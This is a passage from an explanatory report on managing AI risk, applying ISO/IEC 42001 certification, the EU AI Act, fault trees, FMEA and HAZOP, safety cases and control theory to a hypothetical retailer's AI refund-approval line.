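Suppose the reviewer misses 36 of 200 test proposals in March, or 18%. Clause 10.2 requires the retailer to deal with the consequences, look for the cause, consider whether the same problem could occur elsewhere, and later check whether its correction worked. The retailer finds that a backlog had doubled the reviewer's hourly workload, so it caps hourly proposals. In April the reviewer misses 19 of 200, or 9.5%. This process improves the refund line, which previously gave the reviewer no information about past mistakes.

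The same documents contain nothing about the customer who gets paid twice when a confirmation goes missing. Comparing the plan with Annex A can reveal a missing measure but not a hazard that nobody entered in the register. Event logs, another Annex A measure, would at least contain both payments if they covered the payment service, and someone could find them by searching for repeated claim numbers.

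### How often the organisation has to look

Clause 8 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. If the vendor replaces the retailer's second model with a newer version, the 10% miss rate may no longer hold, so the retailer should treat the replacement as a significant change. Under the clause, the retailer decides which changes are significant and how long the intervals are.

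Clause 9 requires two kinds of checks in addition to routine monitoring. In an *internal audit*, people acting for the organisation check whether its management system meets both the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether it works in practice. The organisation must choose impartial auditors, so the manager who designed the refund process would be a poor choice. In a *management review*, top management looks at trends in audit results, monitoring data and past failures, and decides what to improve.

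These checks can be too infrequent to catch a change in an AI system quickly. Suppose the retailer reviewed its error rates only once a year, and the agent's error rate doubled the day after a review. At an extra 0.2 wrong payments a day, 73 more would go out before the next review. The retailer can catch the change sooner by monitoring weekly, as in the example, but it has to choose to do so.

### How certification works

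Certification companies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies assess whether those companies are competent and impartial. For example, the catalogue page for the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) lists BSI with its British accreditor, UKAS, and Bureau Veritas with its French one, COFRAC. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited firm, so a customer should check for the accreditor's name.

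The general procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for companies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. A first certification goes roughly as follows:

1. The organisation defines its scope and runs its management system until it has records to show.
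2. In a stage 1 audit, the auditor reads the main documents and judges whether the organisation is ready.
3. In a stage 2 audit, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and examines a sample of records.
4. The organisation corrects any failures to meet the requirements, or plans how to correct the less serious ones.
5. People at the certification company who did not carry out the audit decide whether to issue the certificate.

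Dhiman reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. These audits cover only part of the system, and a fuller audit comes before renewal.

Auditors can't read every record. If the retailer skipped five of its 52 weekly tests and an auditor picked eight weeks at random, the auditor would see no gap about 42% of the time. A good auditor would reduce this risk by first asking for the full list of test dates. For records that take longer to examine, such as individual refund decisions, sampling is unavoidable, so a clean audit doesn't rule out occasional lapses.

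A *nonconformity* is a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of the organisation's own rules. Auditors call it major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Two skipped tests in a year would probably be minor, but having no risk assessment for the refund agent would probably be major, and the retailer would have to fix it before getting a certificate.

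A wrong payment isn't automatically a nonconformity, because the retailer expects some and has accepted a rate of one every ten days. It could exceed that rate for a month and still keep its certificate if it noticed, investigated and corrected the problem. A competitor that accepted one wrong payment a day could hold the same certificate with ten times the error rate.

### What a certificate tells a customer

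An accredited certificate is evidence that an organisation had a working management system for the activities the certificate covers when the auditors visited. It means that somebody assessed the risks, managers approved the response, and the organisation had a way to correct failures. It doesn't certify that a particular model or product is safe. The auditor of the refund line checks that the retailer tests its reviewer and acts on the results, but doesn't independently measure how many wrong refunds get paid.

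The scope needs careful reading for the same reason. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had obtained accredited certification for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer who uses a different Amazon AI service would have to check whether the current certificate covers it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification for its AI management system. That certification concerns how the company manages AI, so a customer can't infer from it how often a Claude model will make a mistake in a refund line.

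There is a good case for certifying the process anyway. AI systems change when developers retrain them, vendors update them or the incoming data shift, so a test report can quickly go out of date. A management system should catch such changes, because clause 8 calls for a new assessment when they are significant. Certification also gives customers some assurance about matters they couldn't inspect themselves, such as whether staff have a safe way to report concerns. And the yearly visits make it harder for a company to write good policies and then forget them.

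The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that it rewards paperwork. Annex A gives this some support, since 25 of its 38 measures require the organisation to document something. Documents are also easier to audit than judgement. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a risk assessment exists and is signed, but would need much longer, and some knowledge of refunds, to see that it omits double payments. The organisation also normally pays the certification company, which gives the auditor a commercial reason not to be too strict. Accreditation is meant to limit this problem, but the organisation still pays.

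The objection is weaker where the records describe results. The retailer can only produce a year of test results by running the tests or faking them, and faking them is much riskier than writing a vague policy. A certificate's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what the company chose to measure, which the certificate doesn't disclose. A customer could ask for the statement of applicability, the risk criteria and recent monitoring results. Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation makes its necessary control measures available to interested parties "as appropriate", so it has some room to refuse.

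The standard is so recent that very few organisations can have completed a three-year certificate by the end of 2026, so long-term evidence will take time. To measure the effect of certification on harm, researchers would also have to account for the likelihood that more careful companies seek certificates.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as products that must meet legal requirements before they go on the market. Most of its requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those companies use for hiring or assessing creditworthiness. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. The European standards bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, to support Article 17, even though its requirement sounds similar to ISO/IEC 42001.

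The reason is that the two standards differ on what it means to manage risk well. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which appears with CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), instead treats quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

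A refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but suppose the retailer builds an AI system to screen job applicants. The retailer would count as a provider even if it used the system only internally, because the draft treats such use as putting the system into service. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer might find that the system unfairly rejects some qualified applicants, compare this with its own criteria, and have a manager accept the remaining risk. That acceptance wouldn't excuse the retailer from an AI Act requirement that the system failed to meet.

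The two standards still overlap a good deal. According to BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the published version of EN 18286 includes an explanation of how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, concludes from the draft's version of this comparison that most organisations could adapt their existing systems without rebuilding them. The retailer could reuse its document rules, assigned roles and methods for correcting failures. Among other things, it would have to add or strengthen a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring of the product in use, reports of serious incidents, and consultation about fundamental rights.

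ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 also differ in their legal effects. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text. That approval alone did not make it a *harmonised standard*, which is one that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request to help apply EU law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published that July, calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision in the EU's Official Journal.

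Publication there matters because a system that conforms to a listed standard can benefit from a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes this presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. Article 17 is outside that range, so this wording leaves unclear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC claims only that the standard offers a clearer way to demonstrate compliance, especially with Article 17.

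The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. According to Dhiman, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help the retailer prepare for the first deadline, but the retailer would still have to show that the hiring tool itself meets the Act's requirements.

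## Safety engineering: failure analysis, probabilities and safety cases

If nobody thinks of a hazard, a company can miss it in both its NIST profile and its ISO/IEC 42001 risk register. Safety engineers have procedures for finding hazards, and three of the oldest are still widely used. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system and works out what happens when each one fails. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through the flows of material or information and asks how each could go wrong. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts with the bad outcome and traces it back to its causes.

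### FMEA and HAZOP

An FMEA team needs a list of the system's parts or steps and a statement of what each one is for. For each entry, the team writes down the ways it could fail (the *failure modes*), the effect on the next step and on the whole system, the likely causes, and whatever already prevents or detects the failure. It then rates the failure modes and assigns somebody to deal with the worst. The output is a worksheet, and the retailer's might begin like this:

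| Step | Failure mode | Effect | What would catch it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Misreads the date on a receipt | Proposes a refund that nobody owes | Screening model, then reviewer |
| Agent | Rejects an honest claim | The customer gets no refund | Nothing, unless the customer complains |
| Screening model | Passes a wrong proposal | The reviewer receives it | Reviewer |
| Reviewer | Approves a wrong proposal | Wrong payment | Nothing |
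| Payment service | Pays, but the confirmation gets lost | The agent proposes the same refund again | Perhaps nothing, because the claim is genuine |

The last row contains the double payment, which the team finds by asking what happens if the payment service does only one of its two jobs. The team also has to know how the agent reacts when no confirmation arrives, because a team that assumed the agent would wait would miss the hazard.

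Many teams rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. This ranks failures quickly but not very reliably. A failure with ratings of 9, 2 and 5 scores 90, and so does one with ratings of 3, 6 and 5, although the first could kill someone and the second could be an inconvenience. The ratings are ranks, so a 6 needn't mean twice as much as a 3. AI safety benchmarks have a similar problem. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

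HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1960s. Its input is a diagram of the process with the intended flows marked on it. A leader takes the team through each flow with a fixed list of guide words, and for every deviation that could really happen, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed. The retailer could apply the guide words to the payment confirmation:

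| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The confirmation never arrives | The agent proposes the refund again |
| Late | It arrives after the agent has given up waiting | The customer gets paid twice, though nothing got lost |
| More | It arrives twice | The agent marks another open claim as paid |
| Other than | It carries the wrong claim number | One customer gets paid twice and another not at all |

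The "late" row is easy to miss in an FMEA because the payment service has arguably not failed. HAZOP already examines what passes between the parts, so interaction models have less to add to it than to FMEA. HAZOP also takes a lot of time, since applying seven guide words to the refund line's six or so flows would produce about 42 questions to discuss. Both methods depend on who takes part, and both are weaker on hazards in which every part works as specified, such as the premature engine shutdown on the Mars Polar Lander.

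### A fault tree for the refund line

An FMEA usually considers failures one at a time, but the retailer loses money only if a wrong proposal gets past two checks. Fault trees show how failures combine. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes down the bad outcome, or *top event*, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until breaking it down further would add nothing. Causes combine at *gates*. Any one cause is enough at an OR gate, while all must occur at an AND gate.

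- **Top event: the retailer pays money it doesn't owe (OR)**
  - A wrong proposal gets through (AND)
    - The agent wrongly proposes a refund: 0.01
    - The screening model misses it: 0.1
    - The reviewer misses it: 0.2
  - The retailer pays a genuine claim twice (AND)
    - The payment confirmation gets lost
    - The agent proposes the refund again
    - Both checks approve the repeat

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, each with three events. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the civil aviation rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The refund line would break an equivalent rule if the agent could call the payment service directly, because one unauthorised call would be enough to cause the top event.

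To calculate the probability of failure from the tree, the analyst multiplies probabilities at an AND gate and, if the events are rare, adds them at an OR gate. The first branch gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 per claim, or 0.2 wrong payments a day on 1,000 claims. The example has no figures for the second branch, but suppose the retailer makes 500 payments a day, the service loses one confirmation in 1,000, the agent always tries again, and both checks approve the repeat because the claim is genuine. The second branch would then add 0.5 double payments a day, more than twice as many as the first. An analyst who left it out would calculate 0.2 wrong payments a day, and nothing in the calculation would show that this was too low.

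### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the three figures is also only correct if the screening model misses 10% of the errors that this particular agent makes, and the reviewer misses 20% of what then remains. The agent and the screening model might well share a weakness. Both could misread the same faded receipts, for example, because their developers trained them on similar images. If 30% of the agent's errors always fool the screening model as well, and it misses 10% of the others, the result changes a good deal:

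- miss rate of the screening model: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37
- wrong payments: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.2 = 0.74 a day

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several parts that should back each other up. It nearly quadruples the number of wrong payments, although the agent makes no more errors. It also changes which improvements are worth making. With independent checks, halving the screening model's miss rate would halve the wrong payments. Here, halving its miss rate on the other 70% of errors would only reduce wrong payments from 0.74 to 0.67 a day. If the reviewer also missed every error on faded receipts, about 3.1 wrong payments would go out each day.

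The retailer can check for this problem by running the screening model on errors the agent has made. Ten days of claims would provide about 100 such errors. If the model misses about 10 of them, the original figure looks right, and if it misses about 37, the two models share a weakness. A vendor's test on somebody else's bad claims would not reveal that shared weakness.

Engineers try to prevent common-cause failures through *diversity*, building the backup differently from the part it backs up. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from the two bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001, suggests using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware, among other options. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diversity makes a system more reliable, but they point out that it is very hard to say by how much, and that failures can't be assumed to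 be independent. They think a diverse backup probably improves safety a lot but increases confidence in the safety argument rather less.

### Integrity levels and tolerable risk

After estimating a failure rate, engineers need something to compare it with. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in the workplace, describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard for the functional safety of hardware and software. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a protective function working when needed, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) for such functions:

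| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. Suppose a boiler would burst once every ten years without protection, and its owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

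The refund line would fall far short of all these levels. Its 0.2 wrong payments a day are about 0.008 an hour, over 800 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. The retailer's process may still be adequate, because these levels exist mainly for functions that protect people and the environment, and a retailer can often get its money back. The comparison shows how much more reliable critical systems must be than everyday ones. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a developer cannot close that gap by trying harder with the same methods.

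A SIL means something different for software than for a valve. Valves wear out partly at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate by counting failures among many identical valves. A software fault is there from the start and causes the same error whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 therefore links each level to techniques for developing and checking software, with stricter techniques at higher levels. A program developed to SIL 3 has been through a demanding process, but nobody has necessarily measured its failure rate.

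British safety law requires employers to reduce risk *so far as is reasonably practicable*. Even after meeting a target, an employer must continue until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call the resulting risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such rule. If the average wrong refund is $50, 0.2 wrong refunds a day cost the retailer about $3,650 a year. Under the British rule, the retailer would not have to add a second reviewer for $40,000 a year, because the cost would be grossly disproportionate. It would have to add a $500 piece of code that blocks repeated claim numbers, even if its losses were already below its limit.

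TR 5469 lists ALARP alongside other principles that can give different answers. One of them, known by the French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. If the retailer's clerks used to make one wrong payment a day, the AI line would pass at 0.2 a day and even at 0.74. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the choice between principles as social and political, since it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They report that people have judged deaths caused by autonomous vehicles to be 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers, so people might not accept a system that merely matched the old one.

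### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of trials and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, a tester needs a result that would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were that high:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
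3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero failures in 300 trials therefore support the conclusion that the failure rate is at most 1%. The retailer's limit of one wrong payment every ten days is 1 in 10,000 claims, so supporting the conclusion that the system meets it would take about 30,000 claims without a wrong payment. Auditors would have to recheck every claim for a month.

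A refund line that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 claims without a failure. For an even chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 43,000. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 claims in total to support the same conclusion. Testing alone cannot establish the rates that aviation requires for catastrophic failures, around 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

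The calculation also assumes that the trials match the conditions of use. A test on thirty thousand clear receipts from last spring provides little evidence about faded ones at Christmas. TR 5469 likewise notes that statistical testing of an AI system gives a confidence interval for the error rate on a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval is useful only if real inputs resemble the test data. The report also suggests adding extra examples of rare events with serious consequences. This is a good way to find failures, but the tester then has to reweight the results before quoting a failure rate for normal use.

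Testing each stage separately takes fewer trials. If the agent is wrong on 1% of claims and each of the two checks misses 10% of the errors it receives, multiplying the figures gives an error rate of 1 in 10,000. A few hundred or a few thousand trials per stage can give a decent estimate of each figure. But the retailer can multiply them only if the checks fail independently, or if it measured each check on errors that had got past the earlier stages. If it assumes independence, it is replacing most of the 30,000 trials with the assumption that no common cause makes the checks miss the same errors.

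### The safety case

No single test or worksheet can show that a system is acceptably safe, so engineers combine their findings in a safety case. A safety case consists of *claims* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, and *arguments* for why the evidence supports the claims. Some authors prefer the broader term *assurance case*, which can also cover security or performance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the US Department of Defense. Its top claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

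The retailer's case could be much smaller:

- **Top claim:** on the claims it currently receives, the refund line makes at most one wrong payment every ten days.
  - *The team has found the main ways in which wrong payments happen.* Evidence: the FMEA and HAZOP worksheets, and past complaints.
  - *Wrong proposals rarely get through.* Evidence: an audit of the agent, the screening model's results on the agent's own errors, and the weekly reviewer test.
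  - *The retailer doesn't pay a claim twice.* Evidence: tests of the code that blocks repeated claim numbers.
  - *The retailer will notice if any of this changes.* Evidence: monitoring records, and a rule that a new model version triggers new tests.

The argument has to show that the top claim follows from the four smaller ones. As written, it doesn't, because "rarely" is undefined. To fix this, the retailer would have to divide its limit of 0.1 wrong payments a day between wrong proposals and double payments. Finding gaps like this is a large part of a safety case's value.

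Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in such cases. In their method, Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a specific doubt, called a *defeater*, to any part of the argument. The developers must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. One defeater for the retailer would be "the agent and the screening model misread the same receipts". The method also separates a measurement from the more useful claim drawn from it. In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 19 of 200 planted proposals in April. The useful claim would be that the reviewer misses at most 10% of real errors. The measurement supports this only weakly, since 19 in 200 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6% to 14%. The planted proposals may also be easier to spot than real errors.

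A finished safety case should therefore state how safe the system is and how confident its developers are in that answer. For example, they could say they are 80% sure that the system makes at most one wrong payment every ten days. A customer or regulator could reasonably reject a low claimed error rate if the evidence for it is weak.

### What AI developers can take from critical systems

Bloomfield and Rushby use the eight-step safety process to show which steps AI makes difficult. Specification and verification are hard for any model that learns from data, because nobody knows in enough detail how the trained model works. Random tests, *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and robustness checks treat the model as a black box, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such methods provide very low confidence. With a general-purpose model, the first five steps become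 difficult as well, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it, so application developers have to do these steps themselves. For example, the retailer could have listed double refunds as a hazard, but the company that trained its model couldn't have.

Their main practical recommendation is to rely less on the model. Where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check, developers can add a *guard*, a simple and thoroughly verified program that checks each output before it takes effect. Nuclear reactor operators can similarly keep a core safe without a detailed picture of it, by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows and shutting the reactor down when these leave a safe region. The retailer's guard could block any refund that exceeds the purchase price or repeats a paid claim number. It would handle those hazards very well, but it couldn't tell whether a customer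 is lying about a broken vase.

They also advise planning for what happens after an error. A system can return to normal without interruption, stop in a state that limits the damage, or fail and need repair afterwards. Holding large refunds for 24 hours would give the retailer time to cancel a wrong one, even if neither model became more accurate.

None of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned guards or layered defences. The developers mostly relied on adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. An exception was "guaranteed safe AI", a research proposal to prove properties of an AI system against a formal specification and a model of the world. It still covers only three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, the check that requirements address every hazard, and the overall safety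 case, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the most important and failure-prone parts. Their examples come mainly from aviation and nuclear power, where operators are trained and budgets are large. A small retailer could copy the guard fairly cheaply, but probably not the full process.

### A Bayesian model of automation and harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, turn part of this reasoning into a formula:

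expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation) × average severity of harm

The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. In the refund line, the first term is 0.01 and the middle term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the agent would cause 0.2 wrong payments a day. Without the reviewer, the middle term would be 0.1 and the agent would cause 1 wrong payment a day. Without either check, the middle term would be 1 and there would be 10. The formula is essentially the AND gate of a fault tree with severity added, but it is still useful for reporting results because a model's accuracy figure covers only the first term.

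The paper's worked example is an AI system that assesses 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. If 85% of failures cause harm under high automation and 15% do under human review, review reduces harmful incidents from 25.5 to 4.5 a month. At $50,000 per incident, this saves $1.05 million a month for an assumed cost of $100,000. All these numbers are assumptions, including the reviewers' success rate, so the example shows how to do the calculation but provides no evidence that human review works this well.

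Srivastava and Sah also conclude that companies with highly automated systems should move money from improving models to improving oversight. The formula alone doesn't support this. Because the terms multiply, halving either probability halves the expected loss, so the better investment is whichever halving costs less. Their case study is also evidence against this conclusion. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when a faulty software deployment sent out orders automatically. They estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing before deployment to $45 million.

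The model also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah admit that this may not have held at Knight Capital, where heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. The model further assumes that harm only follows a failure, which excludes hazards that arise when every part works as intended. Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work and estimate that it would require more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with low automation.

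### Fitting the methods to AI

AI developers lack the failure records that make fault trees informative for valves and pumps, and safety benchmarks don't replace them. Benchmark pass rates typically lack confidence intervals, and Yu and colleagues recommend calling them observed frequencies rather than probabilities. The thresholds are also far looser than those of functional safety. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) automatically gives an agent the lowest safety score if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. This rule is meant to veto the worst systems, not to set a target, but an agent could avoid the veto even if one in six of its actions were unsafe.

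This objection matters most for rare and severe harms. A retailer can measure how often its refund agent makes errors. If the true rate is 1%, an audit of 2,000 claims would find about 20 errors, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%, which is precise enough for a fault tree. No comparable audit could measure the chance that a model helps somebody cause a catastrophe, because there are too few cases to count.

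A second difficulty is that the system changes. If a vendor updates the screening model every month, the retailer will finish its 30,000-claim test just as the vendor replaces the version it tested. Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance depend on continued monitoring and retesting. TR 5469 is stricter about learning during operation, and its example scheme allows this only for AI that has no effect on a safety function. Neither approach makes the old evidence valid for a new model. The retailer could reduce the problem by keeping the old version until the new one has passed, and by relying more on guards that don't change with the model.

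The lack of a full specification is harder to get around. A programmer can trace a line of code to the requirement behind it and test that requirement. With a trained model, as TR 5469 explains, the training data replace the specification, so there are no separate statements to trace. Fixes can also interfere with each other, because new examples that teach the agent to read faded receipts may change how it handles foreign ones. In response, the report connects testing to hazard analysis, with four questions for the test data:

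- Do they include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- Do they cover the reasonable variations of each one?
- Are they large and diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a tilted photograph of the same receipt?

With these questions, a team can use an FMEA worksheet directly in AI testing, but the tests can still cover only scenarios the team has thought of.

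TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure it. At usage level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, the AI is kept separate so that it can't affect the safety function. The technology is in class I if existing safety standards are sufficient, class II if developers can fill the gaps with additional methods, and class III if no known methods are enough. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III. By analogy, the retailer's screening model would be at level A1. Its agent would be at level C, because the agent's errors determine how often the checks have to work.

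Class III technology can be used only at level D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), for example, the AI predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread, which helps operators understand the situation, while a separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the protection. This design is sensible where a simple device can detect the danger, but less helpful where the protection is itself a judgement, such as whether a refund claim is honest.

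TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information rather than requirements. Part 1 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use them together with existing functional safety standards. BSI says TS 22440 is needed because the general standards lack comprehensive requirements for safety-critical AI. The Serbian standards institute's page shows that part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, and the hydrogen paper described the standard as under development that October. Carmakers already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. According to ISO's *Road vehicles*, it covers topics ranging from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for a safety argument.

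## Control theory: feedback, delay and safe limits

A fault tree can give the average number of wrong refunds a day, but it doesn't show how fast losses build up after something breaks or whether a correction comes soon enough to matter. Control theory can be used to work out both, if its equations describe the real process.

### A process in two equations

Engineers often describe a process that changes in steps like this:

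x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t))

The retailer could use these equations for its queue of open claims, with one step per day.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the queue |
|---|---|---|
| x(t), the state | Everything about the process at time t that affects its future | Claims waiting in the morning |
| u(t), the input | What the controller chooses | Claims the retailer processes that day |
| w(t), the disturbance | Outside influences that the controller doesn't choose | New claims that day |
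| y(t), the measurement | What the controller can see | The number on the dashboard |
| f | The rule that gives the next state | Waiting + new − processed |
| g | The rule that links the measurement to the state | The dashboard shows the true number |

If 1,400 claims are waiting, 1,000 arrive and the retailer processes 1,200, then 1,200 will be waiting the next morning. If claims expired after 30 days, the number waiting would not be enough to predict the next day's queue, so the state would also have to include the age of each claim.

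### Stability, observability and controllability

With feedback, the controller chooses the input based on the measurement. Suppose the retailer wants 1,000 claims waiting each morning and normally receives 1,000 a day. Each day it processes 1,000 claims plus half of any surplus above that target. A queue of 1,400 shrinks to 1,200, 1,100 and 1,050 on the following mornings. A process is *stable* if it settles like this after a disturbance. If the retailer instead processed 2.5 extra claims for each claim above the target, and 2.5 fewer for each claim below it, a queue of 1,100 would go to 850, then 1,225, then about 660, swinging further from the target each day.

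The milder rule also guarantees that a queue within 200 claims of its target will stay within 200, as long as between 900 and 1,100 new claims arrive each day. Half of today's deviation is at most 100, and the variation in new claims adds at most another 100. This proof is firmer than any amount of testing on past queues, but it does not cover a day with 1,500 new claims.

A process is *observable* if the record of inputs and measurements is enough to work out the state. For example, a navigation system that measures only a car's position can work out its speed from two positions. The retailer can't work out how many refunds were wrong from its daily payment total, because the total looks the same whether it includes two wrong refunds or ten. More days of totals wouldn't help, so the retailer needs another measurement, such as an audit.

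A process is *controllable* if its inputs can bring it from any state to any other. The retailer can stop further payments at any time, but if it can't recall money it has already sent, no input can reduce the total paid out by mistake.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) examines whether generative models are controllable in this sense. It treats a conversation as the process, the text as the state and the user's prompts as the input. The measurement can be anything a program can calculate from the output, such as the length of a reply. A model is controllable over a set of lengths if a user can get every length in the set from every starting text. The paper finds that current language and image models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results depend heavily on the setting.

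They establish this by sampling, with a bound on the error. Suppose there are ten categories of length, and the tester ignores any that random prompts produce less than 5% of the time. To be 95% confident of having seen all the others, the tester needs ln(0.05/10) / ln(0.95) samples, which rounds up to 104. The bound requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it depends on how the tester draws the prompts. Someone who searches for an unusual prompt could still produce a category that never appeared in the samples.

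### Requisite variety and human oversight

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetics researcher, published the *law of requisite variety* in 1956. It limits what a controller with few responses can achieve. Suppose the payment service can develop 12 different faults, its operator has three possible fixes, and any given fix leads to a different result for each fault. The operator must use at least one fix for four or more faults, which produces at least four different results. She therefore can't return the service to normal after every fault, however well she chooses.

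The law leaves open whether people can oversee an AI system that is more complex than they are, because it depends on the assumption that one fix gives different results for different faults. A master switch breaks that assumption, since switching off the payment service stops all payments whichever of the 12 faults occurs. Similarly, a guard that blocks refunds above the purchase price works whatever story the customer tells.

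The law is a better argument against oversight that expects reviewers to make fine distinctions without giving them the means to do so. A reviewer who can only approve or reject can't correct a refund that is $30 too high. A reviewer who sees only a one-line summary has to treat all claims with the same summary alike, even if only some are honest. Giving reviewers more information and more options removes these limits but doesn't ensure that they choose well or quickly enough.

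### What delay costs

Suppose a fault in the payment service causes duplicate payments that drain $50 a minute. An alarm goes off after 30 minutes, and a manager needs another 10 minutes to stop the payments. The retailer loses:

$50 × (30 + 10) = $2,000

Every safeguard worked. The alarm detected the fault, the manager responded and the switch stopped the payments, so an auditor who checked each of them separately would find nothing wrong. The loss depends on how fast the money drains and how long the whole response takes, which suggests several ways to reduce it:

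- an alarm after 15 minutes: $50 × 25 = $1,250
- an automatic stop as soon as the alarm goes off: $50 × 30 = $1,500
- a cap on payments that limits the drain to $20 a minute: $20 × 40 = $800

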